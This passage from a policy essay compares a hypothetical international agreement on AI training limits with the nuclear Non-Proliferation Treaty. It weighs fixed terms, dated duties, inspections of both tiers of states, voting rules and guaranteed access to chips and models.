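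The most important difference from the NPT is that states would gain less from their rivals' restraint. Malaysia, for example, would gain much less from Indonesia's restraint in AI training than from Indonesia's nuclear restraint, because an Indonesian model would not threaten it the way a bomb would. An AI bargain would therefore depend more on what the leading states provided in return, and broken promises would probably damage it more than they have damaged the NPT.

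This calculation also leaves out companies. A firm in China or California that publishes its model weights does so for its own reasons, whatever the Brazilian government decides. On present evidence, such releases are a more immediate threat to the bargain than defection by any state, and only upper-tier governments can stop them.

### Design choices and what they would cost the powerful

RWTH Aachen argues that the nuclear regime adopted the instruments governments would accept rather than the most reliable ones. The same would be true for AI, so each of the following choices has a drawback that the United States or China might refuse to accept.

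#### Fixed term or permanent

Du Preez doubts that renewable terms would have given the NPT's non-nuclear members more leverage. The case for a fixed term is stronger for AI, because a limit written in 2026 would probably be wrong by 2031. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

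Washington and Beijing would have to win the other members' consent again every few years. They might also fear that companies would spend the last year preparing to race when the limit expired, a risk Finke acknowledges. A clause like the NPT's original one, which let members decide only how long to extend the treaty, would reduce that risk.

#### Duties with dates and numbers

Lawyers still dispute whether any state has broken Article VI, whereas a breach of New START's numerical limits would have been clear. An AI agreement could set similarly specific obligations, such as requiring the leading states to reserve a stated share of computing power for other members, or to report a dangerous incident to every affected government within, say, three days. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the intrusion into the country's health system.

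The hardest duty to write is the one that would end the two tiers. Finke wants any condition for raising the limit to track the real danger and be easy to verify, but he finds that these aims usually conflict. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but the date has no connection with safety. A panel of experts could judge safety better, but companies would lobby it and governments might reject its verdict. The leading states would dislike both options because neither would leave the decision to them. Trump has said he does not want guardrails that put American leadership at risk, and a promise to share that leadership by a set date would deliberately put it at risk.

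#### Inspecting both tiers

The agency Belfield proposes would inspect companies in the leading states too, much as Sweden wanted the NPT to cover the nuclear powers' civil plants. The leading states would be risking more than the nuclear powers would have, since their companies' most valuable secrets would be inside the inspected buildings. Belfield notes that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. He suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips for tampering with the remote monitoring. That would protect the companies' designs fairly well.

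Military projects are a bigger obstacle, because neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese army is likely to admit foreign inspectors. Inspecting only commercial models would still help, because a Brazilian minister could then tell parliament that American commercial models were under the same rules.

#### Voting instead of consensus

NPT review conferences decide by consensus, so a single state can block agreement. The IAEA's board votes, which allowed it to find Iran in breach in 2025 despite objections. Parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can tighten existing limits for all members by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.

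A similar rule for AI would need a majority in each tier. The lower tier could not outvote the United States and China together, and those two could not impose changes on everyone else. But the upper tier would be small, and one large power might be bound by a decision it had opposed. The United States, which rejects centralised international control of AI, would probably insist on a veto. The small council that Scher and colleagues propose could act quickly, which is a good reason not to require consensus among 190 states, but it does not explain why only the strongest states should sit on the council.

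#### Guaranteed benefits

Article IV of the NPT does not specify how much help members should receive, but an AI agreement could promise them a minimum supply of chips and models, and promise not to cut them off unless an independent panel had found a breach. After June 2026, many governments would probably value the protection against cut-offs more than the guaranteed minimum.

In 2019 the IAEA began stocking a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, from which a member in good standing can buy if its normal supply fails for political reasons. A reserve of computing power in a neutral country could serve the same purpose, although its owners would have to replace the chips every few years, whereas stored fuel lasts much longer.

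The leading states would object that they would enforce the agreement by cutting off access. They would also want to act within hours if somebody found a way around a model's safeguards, as American officials believed had happened with Claude Fable 5. A guarantee of access could allow emergency suspensions of a few days, provided that the suspensions also covered users in the supplier's own country, as the American order of June 2026 did not. Making the supplier share the cost of every suspension would discourage careless ones, though Washington might refuse such a rule for that reason.
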